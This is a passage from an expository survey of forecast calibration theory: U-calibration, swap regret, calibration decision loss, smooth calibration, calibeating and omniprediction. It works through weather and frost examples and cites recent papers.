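|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Spherical score | yes | yes | yes | no |
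| Threshold rule λ_v, with v between 0 and 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Absolute error | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Root loss | no | yes | no | yes |
| Greenhouse dial | no | no | yes | yes |
| Fine for vagueness | no | no | no | no |

The root loss is 1 − √(1 − a) on a dry day (y = 0) and 1 − √a on a wet day (y = 1). The dry-day curve becomes infinitely steep as a approaches 1, and the wet-day curve as a approaches 0, so no constant c is large enough. The fine for vagueness is 1 on a wet day if the action was between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0 otherwise. Its wet-day curve jumps up and then down, so it has none of the four properties, but the gap between its wet-day and dry-day curves has a total variation of only 2.

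The spherical score is not convex, because its dry-day penalty rises more and more slowly once the forecast passes about 64%, but it is still Lipschitz. Liu and colleagues show that a proper loss with a weight function w is Lipschitz with constant c exactly when w(v) is at most c/max(v, 1 − v) at almost every threshold v. The smallest possible c is 2 for squared loss and about 1.62 for the spherical score. A threshold rule has no such constant because all its weight is at one point.

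A bounded loss can fall outside the bounded-variation class. Let the dry-day loss be 0, and let the wet-day loss be 1 if 1/a rounded down is odd and 0 if it is even. As a approaches 0, the gap between the two losses flips between 0 and 1 infinitely often, so its variation is unbounded. The class still includes some erratic losses, because only the gap must have bounded variation. For example, if the wet-day and dry-day losses were the same erratic function of a, the gap would be 0 everywhere.

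For any chosen accuracy, one finite set of step positions is enough to approximate the gaps of all Lipschitz losses with a given constant, but no finite set is enough for all bimonotone losses. If the loss is Lipschitz with constant 1, moving the action by 0.05 changes the gap by at most 0.1. A staircase with steps at the 21 multiples of 0.05 therefore stays within 0.1 of the gap, and the same 21 positions work for every such loss. For a bounded-variation loss, Okoroafor and colleagues start a new step whenever the gap has moved by more than 0.1. This also takes about 20 steps, but their positions depend on the loss. The umbrella owner needs a step at 10%, and a neighbour with slightly different costs might need one at 11%. Approximating a step of height 1 with an error below 1/2 requires a jump at exactly the same place, so no finite set of positions works for all threshold rules, or therefore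 for all bimonotone losses.

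## Why can every user trust a calibrated forecast, and is calibration necessary?

A forecaster can do well on squared loss and still mislead some users. In the 100-day example of Kleinberg and colleagues, the forecaster is right on 80% of the 50 wet days and 80% of the 50 dry ones, which beats the base rate on squared loss but doubles the umbrella owner's loss. The original example has a user who bets every day at nine-to-one odds. Betting on rain wins 0.9 on a wet day and loses 0.1 on a dry one, and betting against rain does the reverse, so the user should bet on rain whenever the forecast is at least 10%. Following the forecasts earns 36 + 4 − 9 − 1 = 30. A user who acted on the base rate of 50% would bet on rain every day and earn 45 − 5 = 40. Over T days, the user earns 0.3T from the forecasts and 0.4T from the base rate, so the regret grows in proportion to T.

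Choosing a different score doesn't help, because for any bounded proper loss, Kleinberg and colleagues construct forecasts that do as well as the base rate on that loss but give some other user a regret proportional to T. In their construction, it rains on half of the days, and the forecaster states only 0% or 100%, with the same fraction f of mistakes on wet and dry days. The forecaster does better than the base rate at f = 0 and worse at f = 1, so they tie at some f in between. For squared loss, they tie at f = 1/4, where both have an average loss of 0.25 a day.

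Suppose a user faces squared loss but can opt out on any day for a fixed loss of 0.05. When the forecast is 0% or 100%, the user expects no loss, so never opts out and loses 0.25 a day. Acting on the base rate, the user would expect to lose 0.25, so would opt out every day and lose only 0.05. The regret is 0.2T, which does not show up under squared loss alone. The general proof adds a similar option to any other proper loss.

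### Calibration protects every user

Calibrated forecasts don't have this problem. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a user's payoffs lie between −1 and 1, then

regret against the base rate ≤ 4 × Cal,

where Cal is the total calibration error. The proof only needs the loss gap, Δ(a) = ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0).

Take all the days with forecast p, and let r be the fraction of them on which it rained. The user took the action a = k(p) on all of these days, so the average loss was R(a, r). Let b be any other action. The expected loss of an action is a straight line in the probability, with slope equal to the loss gap, so

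R(a, r) = R(a, p) + (r − p)·Δ(a)

R(b, r) = R(b, p) + (r − p)·Δ(b).

The user chose a because R(a, p) is no larger than R(b, p). Subtracting the second line from the first therefore gives

R(a, r) − R(b, r) ≤ (r − p)·(Δ(a) − Δ(b)) ≤ 4·|r − p|.

The last step holds because losses between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2. Multiplying by the number of days n_p turns the right-hand side into 4·|m_p − p·n_p|, which is 4 times the term for p in the calibration error. Choosing b as the best action for the base rate and summing over all forecast values proves the bound.

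The constant depends on how much the outcome matters to the user. It is 2 for losses between 0 and 1, and 1 for the umbrella owner, whose gaps are 0.9 and −0.1. The factor of 4 is sometimes needed. Suppose the forecast is 50% on each of 100 days and it rains on 40 of them, so the calibration error is 10. A user wins 1 for each correct guess about the weather, loses 1 for each wrong one, and guesses rain when the forecast is 50%. The user loses 20 overall, while someone acting on the 40% base rate would have guessed dry every day and won 20, so the regret is 40, four times the calibration error.

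If the calibration error grows more slowly than T, every user's regret per day shrinks to zero or below. This holds even if the forecaster doesn't know who the users are and the users know nothing about the weather. Calibration guarantees only that following the forecasts is no worse than acting on the base rate, since a forecaster who always predicts the base rate is also perfectly calibrated.

### Useful forecasts that are badly calibrated

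Calibration is not necessary for users to trust a forecast. Suppose it rains on half of T days and the forecast is always 50%, so the calibration error is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues then move each forecast towards the outcome by a different amount, always less than 0.001. A wet day might get 50.03% and a dry day 49.98%. No forecast now appears twice, so each is compared with a single outcome and is off by almost 1/2, which raises the calibration error to almost T/2.

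No user is worse off, because every induced loss is proper, every proper loss is bimonotone, and a bimonotone loss never rises when the forecast moves towards the outcome. Some users gain a great deal. For example, the party host, whose threshold is 50%, now moves indoors on exactly the wet days and has zero loss.

Nudging the forecasts the other way, away from the outcomes, gives almost the same calibration error, just over T/2. But the host now makes the wrong choice every day and loses T/2, against T/4 for acting on the base rate. Calibration error hardly distinguishes the best possible forecasts for the host from the worst. (Measures of near-calibration, which treat 50% and 50.1% as almost the same forecast, rate both sets as nearly perfect.)

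Only someone who already knows the weather can nudge forecasts towards it, but miscalibrated forecasts can be harmless without any foresight. Suppose it rains for 50 days and then stays dry for 50, and each day's forecast is the fraction of wet days so far, starting at 100%. After the rain stops, the forecast slides from 100% to about 51%, and every one of these forecasts is far too high. The calibration error is about 35, and over longer records of the same shape it stays near 0.35 per day. (The 0.5 that Kleinberg and colleagues print is too high.)

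A user with a threshold of 80% keeps acting for 13 dry days and loses 10.4. If the same user relied on the base rate of 50% instead, they would never act and would lose 0.2 on each of the 50 wet days, or 10 in total. At every threshold below 100%, the two totals differ by less than 1, however long the record is.

### U-calibration and V-calibration

Calibration error can be large even when no user is worse off, so Kleinberg and colleagues propose measuring users' regret directly. The U-calibration error of a record is the largest regret against the base rate under any proper loss with values between −1 and 1. Since induced losses are proper, a low U-calibration error means low regret for every user with losses in that range.

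The V-calibration error, the largest regret under any V-shaped loss, is twice the largest regret under any threshold rule λ_v. The two errors satisfy

V-calibration error ≤ U-calibration error ≤ 2 × V-calibration error.

The first inequality holds because V-shaped losses are proper and lie between −1 and 1. The second is the earlier bound for weighted sums of threshold rules. With losses between −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the total weight is at most 4, so the regret is at most 4 times the largest regret under any λ_v. This bound equals twice the V-calibration error.

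One can work out the regret under λ_v by counting. If v is below the base rate, someone acting on the base rate acts every day, and a user of the forecasts does something different only on days with a forecast below v. On those days, not acting saves v if it stays dry and costs 1 − v if it rains. So

regret under λ_v = (1 − v) × (wet days with a forecast below v) − v × (dry days with a forecast below v).

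If v is above the base rate, someone acting on the base rate never acts, and

regret under λ_v = v × (dry days with a forecast of at least v) − (1 − v) × (wet days with a forecast of at least v).

The invented twenty-day record has a base rate of 0.4 and forecasts of 20%, 50% and 75%. The forecasts have a calibration error of 2, but their regret is never positive.

| Threshold v | up to 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 and above |
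|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret under λ_v | 0 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −0.6 | 0 |

The U-calibration error of this record is therefore zero, and every user did at least as well with the forecasts as with the base rate.

The 100-day record with 80% correct forecasts does much worse. The regret under λ_v approaches 10 as v approaches 0, so the V-calibration error is 20. When the newspaper's losses are rescaled to run from −1 to 1, its regret approaches 40 as the penalty for "no idea" shrinks towards the reward for being right, so the U-calibration error is 40, twice the V-calibration error.

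### One random forecast for every threshold

As with calibration, a forecaster who doesn't know the future can't keep the U-calibration error low with a predictable rule, because an adversary can put every forecast on the wrong side of 50%. The party host then loses T/2, but would lose at most T/4 by acting on the base rate. Forecasting the past average rate of rain fails even on a simple pattern. If dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry one, the past average is 50% before every later dry day and below 50% before every wet one, so the host is wrong every day.

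Kleinberg and colleagues solve the problem with an algorithm called ForecastHedge. It builds on Hedge, a standard method for repeatedly choosing between actions without forecasts. Hedge picks each action with probability proportional to e^(η × the action's total payoff so far), where η = 1/√T. On any sequence of outcomes, its expected regret against the best fixed action is at most of order √T.

Suppose a user with threshold v earns v − y by betting against rain and y − v by betting on it. If a fraction β̂ of the first t − 1 days were wet, betting against rain would have earned (t − 1)(v − β̂), and betting on it would have lost the same amount. On day t, Hedge therefore bets against rain with probability

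1 / (1 + e^(−2η(t − 1)(v − β̂))).

This probability rises with v because a user with a higher threshold needs more convincing that it will rain. Since it rises, it can also serve as the cumulative distribution of a random number. The forecaster therefore draws p at random so that, for every v below 1, the chance that p is at most v equals this probability. A user with threshold v bets against rain when the forecast is below v, which happens exactly as often as Hedge would bet against rain. A single published number thus makes every user behave as if they were running Hedge with their own payoffs.

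For example, suppose T is 10,000 and 40 of the first 100 days were wet. The forecast for day 101 is 0% with probability 0.31, 100% with probability 0.23, and otherwise somewhere in between. If 40% of the first 5,000 days were wet, the forecast for day 5,001 is within 3 percentage points of 40% nine times out of ten.

The guarantee for Hedge covers each user's expected regret separately, whereas U-calibration error is the largest regret of any user on the same run. Kleinberg and colleagues bound this largest regret using the fact that users with higher thresholds act on fewer days. Because the forecaster makes a fresh random draw each day, the numbers of wet and dry days on which users act stay within about √T of their expected values at all thresholds at once. The expected V-calibration error is therefore at most of order √T, and so is the expected U-calibration error.

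No forecaster can guarantee regret of lower order than √T. If a fair coin decides the weather, the host expects to lose T/4 whatever the forecasts are. Someone who knew in hindsight whether wet or dry days were more common would expect to lose about 0.2√T less, because the two counts are rarely equal. Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2024) prove in *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* that for K possible outcomes the lowest achievable expected regret, uniformly over bounded proper losses, is of order √(K·T).

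### Calibration error grows faster

Ordinary calibration error against an adversary must grow faster than √T, because the best achievable exponent lies between the 0.54389 and 0.6629 given earlier. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, proved the lower bound, improving on the T^0.528 bound from 2021. Their adversary chooses all the outcomes without seeing any forecasts. They also proved the first upper bound below T^(2/3), but did not give its exponent.

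The table shows the size of each expression after a million days, ignoring the constants in front.

| Error | Bound | Size at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| U-calibration | √T, from above and below | 1,000 |
| Calibration, lower bound | T^0.54389 | 1,830 |
| Calibration, upper bound | T^0.66294 | 9,500 |
| Calibration, classical upper bound | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

Dagan and colleagues study both calibration bounds through a board game. To see the idea behind it, suppose the forecaster knows the true chance of rain each day, and it has rained too often on days with a 60% forecast. If the true chance today is 50%, the forecaster can cancel some of the old error by stating 60%. If the true chance is 70%, stating 60% would add to the error.

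In the game, each cell in a row stands for a different range of probabilities. A plus sign marks an error from too much rain, and a minus sign marks an error from too little. Each round, one player points at an empty cell. The other player, who stands in for the forecaster, may erase any plus signs to the right of that cell and any minus signs to its left, and must then put a sign in the cell. The signs left at the end are errors that the forecaster could not cancel. If the first player could always make the number of surviving signs proportional to n in a game with n cells and n rounds, then calibration error would have to grow roughly like T^(2/3). Dagan and colleagues found a strategy for the second player that leaves at most about n^(1−ε) signs for some small ε, and turned it into a better forecaster. Dai and Fishelson simplified the strategy and lost less in the conversion to a forecaster.

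The minimax step in these proofs does not provide an efficient way to compute the forecasts. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* gives an efficient algorithm, again with an unspecified exponent below 2/3 in the error bound.

### Faster rates for smoother losses

The √T rate is the best possible for the party host, but not for everyone. Luo and colleagues show that forecasting the past average gives regret of order log T for every bounded, Lipschitz proper loss, including squared loss.

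The proof starts with an imaginary forecaster who sees each day's outcome in advance and forecasts the average of all outcomes up to and including that day. This forecaster never does worse than the base rate. Suppose that is true for the first t − 1 days. The forecaster's total loss over those days is then no higher than that of any fixed forecast, including the average of the first t outcomes. On day t the forecaster states that average, so the two have the same loss that day and the claim also holds for t days.

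The real forecaster's average leaves out today's outcome, so on day t it differs from the imaginary forecaster's average by at most 1/t. Under squared loss, this difference adds at most 2/t to that day's loss. The sum of these bounds over T days grows like 2·ln T, and over a million days the regret is less than 30.

Under this rule, the host loses T/4 in the alternating weather. ForecastHedge protects the host but does badly on squared loss, as Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* using an unbroken drought. On each of roughly √T days after the first, ForecastHedge states 100% with a probability of at least 0.119. When T is a million, these roughly 1,000 days add at least 119 to the expected squared loss, while stating 0% every day would have given a loss of zero.

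Their remedy is to add noise to the past average, with a standard deviation of roughly 1/√t on day t, and clip the result to between 0% and 100%. This amounts to running Hedge with an η that starts large and shrinks as 1/√t, instead of one fixed at 1/√T. Threshold users still have a regret of order √T. Under squared loss, the noise increases the expected loss on day t by its variance, about 1/t, for a total of order log T. In the earlier example, with 40 wet days out of 100, the noise on day 101 has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, whereas ForecastHedge would state 0% or 100% more than half of the time.

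*Dirichlet Follow-the-Leader Closes the Gap in Simultaneous Multiclass U-Calibration* (Dewasurendra, 2026) gives an even simpler rule. For two outcomes, the forecaster draws p from a Beta distribution, a distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1, whose two parameters are the numbers of wet and dry days so far. After 40 wet days and 60 dry ones, the draws have a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If it never rains, every forecast after the first is 0%.

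For any proper loss with values between −1 and 1, the expected regret is at most 4√(2T). For smooth losses, whose slope cannot increase too quickly, it is of order log T, and for squared loss over a million days it is at most 37. As in the proof for the past average, a forecaster who could count today's outcome before making the draw would have expected regret of at most zero. Leaving out today's outcome adds little regret, because one more wet day barely changes the distribution once there have been many.

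The guarantee is for bounded losses only. Under log loss, stating 0% throughout a drought gives an infinite loss when the rain comes.

Both papers bound the expected regret for each loss separately, which Luo and colleagues call pseudo-U-calibration. This is weaker than bounding the expected largest regret across losses. For two outcomes and weather fixed in advance, the argument that Kleinberg and colleagues used for ForecastHedge should also give the stronger bound, since it needs only independent daily draws. Dewasurendra leaves open whether the stronger bound holds in general. All of these rates are for regret against the base rate, and Liu and colleagues show that they do not hold against comparators that use features.

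### When users do need calibration

The proof of the factor-4 bound compares the user's action a with any other action b, and b can be different for each forecast. Calibration therefore limits regret against a stronger benchmark than the base rate. A user's swap regret is their total loss minus the loss after the best consistent change of actions, such as setting the dial to 0.1 every time they had set it to 0.2. Kleinberg and colleagues show that swap regret is also at most 4 times the calibration error.

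For swap regret, calibration is necessary as well. Consider a user with squared loss, whose action is the forecast itself. The best replacement for p is the actual frequency of rain on the days with that forecast, so the swap regret is

Σ_p n_p·(p − m_p/n_p)²,

which is the calibration part of Foster and Hart's split. For the twenty-day record it is 0.27, even though the U-calibration error is zero. It is always at least Cal²/T, so if the calibration error stays above some fixed fraction of T, this user's swap regret also grows in proportion to T.

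Swap regret can be a harsh standard. If no forecast ever repeats, the best replacement in hindsight turns each one into 0% or 100%, which nobody could have known to do at the time. But Kleinberg and colleagues point out that swap regret matters when the outcomes come from an opponent, for instance when each player in a game forecasts the others' moves. An opponent can manipulate a player who has low regret only against fixed actions, but not one with low swap regret. When people's actions don't affect the outcomes, as with the weather, they see no obvious benefit from insisting on calibration over U-calibration.

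## What does imperfect calibration cost a decision maker?

Miscalibrated forecasts can greatly increase one user's loss without affecting another's. To measure the effect on a particular user, we can split their loss into a part that relabelling the forecasts would remove and a part that would remain. The earlier split of squared loss into calibration and refinement is one example, and every proper loss can be split this way.

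Take the n_p days with forecast p, and let r_p be the fraction of them on which the event happened. The average loss on those days is the expected loss of stating p when the probability is r_p. That equals the lowest expected loss available, L(r_p), plus the cost of the misreport, D(p, r_p). Adding up over all the forecasts gives

total loss = Σ_p n_p·D(p, r_p) + Σ_p n_p·L(r_p).

The first sum is the calibration part and the second is the refinement part. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart prove this split for every proper loss. A recalibration map replaces each forecast with another number. Mapping p to r_p reduces every D to zero, and no other recalibration map gives a lower average loss under any proper loss, so the same map suits every user.

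Here is an invented record of 100 nights of frost forecasts. One user has squared loss. The other is the farmer who covers the crop when the forecast reaches 30%, whose loss is the threshold rule λ_0.3 plus a term that does not depend on the forecast.

| Forecast | Nights | Frosts | Frequency | Squared: calibration | Squared: refinement | λ_0.3: calibration | λ_0.3: refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
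| 10% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 0.5 | 8.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 40% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 1.2 | 7.2 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.2 | 4.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| All | 100 | 42 | 42% | 1.9 | 19.4 | 0 | 12.4 |

All three forecasts are wrong by 10 or 20 percentage points, and recalibration would reduce the squared-loss user's total loss by 1.9. It would not reduce the farmer's loss, because each forecast is on the same side of the farmer's 30% threshold as its observed frequency. It would help a neighbour with a threshold of 50%. On the 30 nights with a 40% forecast, this neighbour leaves the crop uncovered and loses 0.5 on each of the 18 frosts, or 9 in total. Covering the crop on those nights would have reduced the loss to 6.

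A farmer who believed the forecasts would still be surprised, since they would expect λ_0.3 to add up to 10.1 over the 100 nights and the actual total is 12.4. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* lists the absence of such surprises as a benefit of calibration separate from the absence of regret.

### The largest cost to any user

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) defines the calibration decision loss as the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain per day, on average, from recalibrated forecasts. In the frost record it is 0.10. One user who would gain this much loses 1 for an unprotected frost and 2/3 for covering needlessly, so they are indifferent when the forecast is 40%. They break the tie by not covering and lose 18 in total on those nights, when covering would have lost them 8.

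The calibration error of the same record is 13, or 0.13 per night. Hu and Wu prove that the calibration decision loss is at least the square of the per-day calibration error and at most twice the per-day error. The lower bound holds because a user with squared loss has a swap regret per day of at least that square.

U-calibration error, which compares a user's loss with the loss from always acting on the base rate, can be zero when the calibration decision loss is large. In one of Hu and Wu's examples, the forecast is 25% on half of the days, when it never rains, and 75% on the other half, when it always rains. Suppose a newspaper loses 1 for a wrong prediction, 0.25 for printing "no idea" and nothing for a correct prediction. Under either forecast, it is indifferent between printing "no idea" and predicting the more likely outcome. If it always prints "no idea", it loses 0.25 a day, the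 same as it would lose by acting on the 50% base rate, so it has no regret against the base rate. If the forecasts were recalibrated to 0% and 100%, it would lose nothing.

Against an adversary, Hu and Wu's forecaster keeps the expected calibration decision loss to order (log T)/√T per day, or √T·log T in total. As with U-calibration error, no forecaster can guarantee a total below order √T. Total calibration error must grow at least as fast as T^0.54389, so over a long enough record every user's loss from miscalibration is much smaller than the calibration error.

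This is because a threshold user loses only from errors in forecasts near their own threshold. Suppose there are 10,000 days and the forecaster uses each of the values 1%, 2%, …, 100% on 100 days. It rains 10 percentage points more often than forecast when the forecast is below 50%, and 10 points less often otherwise. The calibration error is 1,000. The party host, whose threshold is 50%, makes a mistake only when the forecast and the actual frequency of rain are on opposite sides of 50%, so only forecasts between 40% and 59% can cause one. Under λ_0.5, the host loses 100 in total from these mistakes, and no other threshold user loses more.

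As in this example, Hu and Wu's forecaster uses about √T different values and keeps the outcome frequency for each value p within about 1/√n_p of p. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) attributes the good rate to outcomes being limited to yes or no.

### Why a sample cannot measure this cost

Someone checking a forecaster has only a finite record, and the calibration decision loss of that record can be badly misleading. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each forecast is a random number between 1/3 and 2/3 and is exactly the true probability. No forecast repeats, so a recalibration map can send each one to the outcome that followed it, which reduces the squared loss from at least 1/9 per day to zero. The record's calibration decision loss is therefore at least 1/9, however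 long the record is, even though the forecaster is perfect.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* compares a calibrated forecaster with one for whom each forecast value is always followed by the same outcome. Their records look alike until a forecast value repeats, so no calculation can tell them apart before then. The first repeat takes roughly √d days if there are d equally likely forecast values, and no amount of data is enough if the number of values is unlimited.

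Bairaktari and colleagues get around this by having each user round the forecast down to a multiple of 1/m and act on the rounded number. A recalibration map can then no longer treat every day separately, and any user could gain at most twice the calibration error of the rounded forecasts. With T days and m near T^(1/3), this bound shrinks like T^(−1/3) for a calibrated forecaster. Their own measure replaces the sharp bin edges with soft ones and has nearly the smallest sampling error possible. They argue that rounding is a mild requirement because users fully control it.

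### Smooth calibration

Another way to cope with forecasts that never repeat is to treat nearby forecasts as nearly the same. The smooth calibration error is the largest value of

(1/T)·Σ_t w(p_t)·(y_t − p_t)

over all weight functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and whose slope is never steeper than 1. Without the limit on the slope, the best w would be 1 or −1 separately for each forecast, and the result would be the ordinary calibration error per day.

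Suppose it rains on half of the days, and the forecast is 49% on every wet day and 51% on every dry day. The ordinary calibration error is 0.51 per day. The smooth calibration error is a weighted average of the forecast errors in which the weights at 49% and 51% can differ by at most 0.02, so it is only 0.0051. The smooth error is within a factor of two of the smallest average shift that would make the forecasts calibrated. Here, moving every forecast to 50% would calibrate them with a shift of 0.01. Unlike the ordinary error, the smooth error can be estimated accurately from a sample.

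But the party host is wrong every day, just as with the earlier forecasts that were nudged away from the outcomes. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that the smooth calibration error can be as small as one likes while a user loses as much as possible. The host would be right every day if each forecast p were replaced with 1 − p.

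Adding noise to the forecasts restores a guarantee. Each day, add a random number drawn uniformly between −σ and σ, and cut the result off at 0% and 100%. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, for every bounded proper loss, recalibrating the noisy forecasts can then lower the average loss by at most a constant times

σ + (smooth calibration error)/σ.

The best choice of σ is about the square root of the smooth calibration error, which makes the bound of that order too.

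The proof uses the loss gap Δ, which measures how much the outcome matters to a user after they act. A tiny change in the forecast can make Δ jump. Adding noise keeps the average Δ from jumping, because two forecasts a distance d apart then produce nearly the same range of noisy numbers, and the average changes by at most about d/σ. Multiplied by σ, this average is a permitted weight function, up to a constant, so the smooth calibration error limits the harm from miscalibration. The bound also includes the term σ because noise moves even a correct forecast by up to σ.

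With σ = 0.1 in the example, the host is wrong on 55% of the days instead of all of them. The best relabelling of the noisy forecasts would still be wrong on 45%, so recalibration lowers the error rate by 10 percentage points, compared with 100 without noise. The noise has also hidden useful information, since reversing the noise-free forecasts would have made the host right every day.

For this reason the comparison must use the noisy forecasts on both sides. A map applied to the original 49% and 51% would make no mistakes, which the noisy forecasts can't match. Alternative forecasts that are already calibrated don't need noise, however. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) proved that the noisy forecasts do nearly as well as any calibrated forecasts close to the originals, with a penalty of about d/σ when the average distance from the originals is d. Gopalan and colleagues reduce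 that part of the penalty to about d.

They also show that their bound needs both terms. Suppose an event happens every day and the forecast is always 100%. With σ = 0.1, the noisy forecast falls below 95% a quarter of the time, so a user who acts only when the forecast is at least 95% fails to act on those days, even though the event is certain.

### Allowing only rising maps

People usually assume that a higher forecast should stay higher after recalibration, and *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* measures the calibration decision loss against such increasing maps rather than every possible relabelling. For a user with one threshold, an increasing map only moves the cutoff at which the user acts. A sample of order log(1/ε)/ε² days is enough to estimate this restricted loss to within ε, however many forecast values there are.

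Maps with a gentle slope are harder, because no finite sample is enough for them. A map that stays between 49.9% and 50.1% can have a gentle slope and still cross 50% many times, and each crossing reverses the host's action. With fine enough wiggles, such a map can fit any record.

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes isotonic regression, the nondecreasing map that is best for every user on a given record. It starts with the observed frequency for each forecast and merges neighbours whose frequencies are in the wrong order, as in this invented record.

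| Forecast | Days | Wet days | Frequency | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 30% |
| 20% | 10 | 3 | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 30% |
| 70% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 80% |

The frequencies 40% and 30% are in the wrong order, so the algorithm pools those 20 days and gets 35%. That is higher than the next frequency, 20%, so it pools again and gets 30%. Since 30% is below 80%, it stops.

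Each merge is safe for every proper loss. Suppose two neighbouring groups are in the wrong order, and a rising map gives them different labels. The group with the higher frequency then has the lower label. A single number can always replace both labels without moving either one away from its own group's frequency. Moving a forecast towards the true frequency never raises a proper loss, so no user is worse off. The paper also shows that a map learned from a sample of order log(1/ε)/ε² days has an expected loss on new days within ε of the best rising map's, for every bounded proper loss.

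Bairaktari and colleagues object that restricting the maps weakens the guarantee, but they wrongly list overconfidence among the faults that rising maps miss. A rising map can correct overconfidence by sending 10% to 20% and 90% to 80%. It can't correct forecasts in the wrong order, like the first three rows of the table. Full recalibration would label them 40%, 30% and 20%, and a user with a threshold of 25% would save 0.5 over the 40 days. With only ten days per forecast, though, the reversed order could easily be due to chance.

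Equal-mass binning can correct forecasts that are in the wrong order. It sorts the days by forecast, cuts them into bins with about the same number of days in each, and replaces every forecast with the observed frequency in its bin. A forecast so common that it would overfill a bin gets its own bin. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* compares this method with all maps from old forecasts to new ones for which, at any threshold, the old forecasts that lead to action form at most r separate ranges. Rising maps have r = 1.

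For a given threshold, at most 2r bins can contain a point where such a map switches between acting and not acting. In every other bin the map always leads to the same action, and acting on the bin's own frequency is at least as good as following the map, apart from sampling error. The 2r exceptions contain few days if the bins are small. The paper's guarantee needs a sample of order r²/ε⁴. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 160,000 for ε = 0.05 and r = 1, compared with 400 for isotonic regression.

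### Calibeating

These methods need a finished record, but a forecaster can also recalibrate someone else's forecasts as they arrive. Foster and Hart call this calibeating. The forecaster aims for an average loss no higher than the refinement part of the other forecaster's loss, up to an error that vanishes over time. Their simplest rule is to forecast the fraction of wet days among the earlier days on which the other forecaster gave the same forecast as today.

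The forecaster who said 75% on odd days, when it always rained, and 25% on even days, when it never did, has a total squared loss of 6.25 over 100 days. A calibeater who starts each bin at 50% has a loss of 0.25 on each of the first two days and none afterwards.

Learning the frequencies is usually slower. In the 100-night frost record, if the frosts fall in random order within each bin, the calibeater loses on average about 3.2 more than the refinement part of 19.4. Recalibration reduces the loss by only 1.9, so the calibeater does worse than the original forecaster. Over 10,000 nights with the same frequencies, learning adds about 6 to the loss and recalibration removes 190.

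*Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) extends the idea to any proper loss by running a separate forecaster for each value that the rival uses. The days on which the rival uses a given value form a bin. The refinement part of the loss in a bin is the total loss of the best fixed forecast there, so the excess over it is ordinary regret. If a method has regret α(T), for a concave function α, and the rival uses N different values, the total excess is at most N·α(T/N). If α(T) = √T, this bound is √(N·T), or about 316 for ten values over 10,000 days.

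A forecaster who calibeats a rival under squared loss may not do so under other users' losses. Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. The rival says 0% on 10 dry days and 5/9 on the other 90. A new forecaster says 30% on 50 days, of which 15 are wet, and 70% on the other 50, of which 35 are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the new forecaster has the lower squared loss, 21 against 22.2. But the umbrella owner, whose threshold is 10%, loses 4 with the rival's forecasts and 5 with the new ones, because only the rival identifies days when the owner can leave the umbrella at home. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart) gives an example where the second loss is the spherical score, so the problem also occurs with continuous losses.

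To fix this, they group the days by the rival's forecast and the new forecast together, and show that a randomised forecaster can be nearly calibrated within every combination of the two. The total loss is then close to the refinement part for these finer bins. Because L is concave, splitting a bin never raises the refinement part. The total is therefore at most slightly above the rival's refinement part for every bounded proper loss at once.

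Forecasting the past frequency in the rival's bin also works for many losses at once, provided they are Lipschitz. It fails for the party host because, if the rival always forecasts 50%, it is the same as forecasting the past average, which made the host wrong every day in alternating weather. *Calibeating for general proper losses* (2026) gives one algorithm with regret of order log T for squared loss, log loss and every Lipschitz proper loss, and uses it for calibeating. Foster and Hart's 2026 results don't cover log loss because it is unbounded.

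Foster and Hart also calibeat several rivals at once by grouping days by the combination of their forecasts. The number of bins grows quickly with each added rival. Three rivals who each use ten values can produce 1,000 combinations, and the forecaster has to learn the frequency for each one separately.

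## What do the two conditions do when forecasts must compete with other predictors?

Suppose it rains on 40 of 100 days. The barometer is low on 50 mornings, and 30 of those days are wet. It is high on the other 50, and 10 of those are wet. A forecaster who forecasts 40% every day is perfectly calibrated, and no user has any regret against the base rate. But the party host, whose threshold is 50%, stays outdoors every day and loses 20 in total. A host who ignored the forecasts and moved indoors whenever the barometer was low would have lost 15, with 10 from moving indoors on 20 dry days and 5 from staying out on 10 wet ones.

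The barometer rule is a comparator f that maps the context x to an action f(x). Calibration does not guarantee that acting on the forecasts does as well as following this rule, because calibration concerns only the forecasts and the outcomes, and the rule uses x.

### Omniprediction

A forecaster is an omnipredictor for a class of losses and a class F of comparators if, for every loss ℓ in the class,

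Σ_t ℓ(k(p_t), y_t) ≤ min over f in F of Σ_t ℓ(f(x_t), y_t) + a small error.

The forecasts are the same for every loss, but the map k and the best comparator can depend on the loss. Gopalan and colleagues introduced the idea in *Omnipredictors* for the batch setting, which uses averages over a distribution instead of totals. Garg and colleagues defined the online version, in which the error must grow more slowly than T. U-calibration is the special case where the losses are proper and every comparator is constant.

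The true probabilities would satisfy this definition for any losses and any comparators, but in general nobody can learn them from a sample. An omnipredictor only has to do as well as the rules in F. It usually can't be one of those rules, since different users may need different ones.

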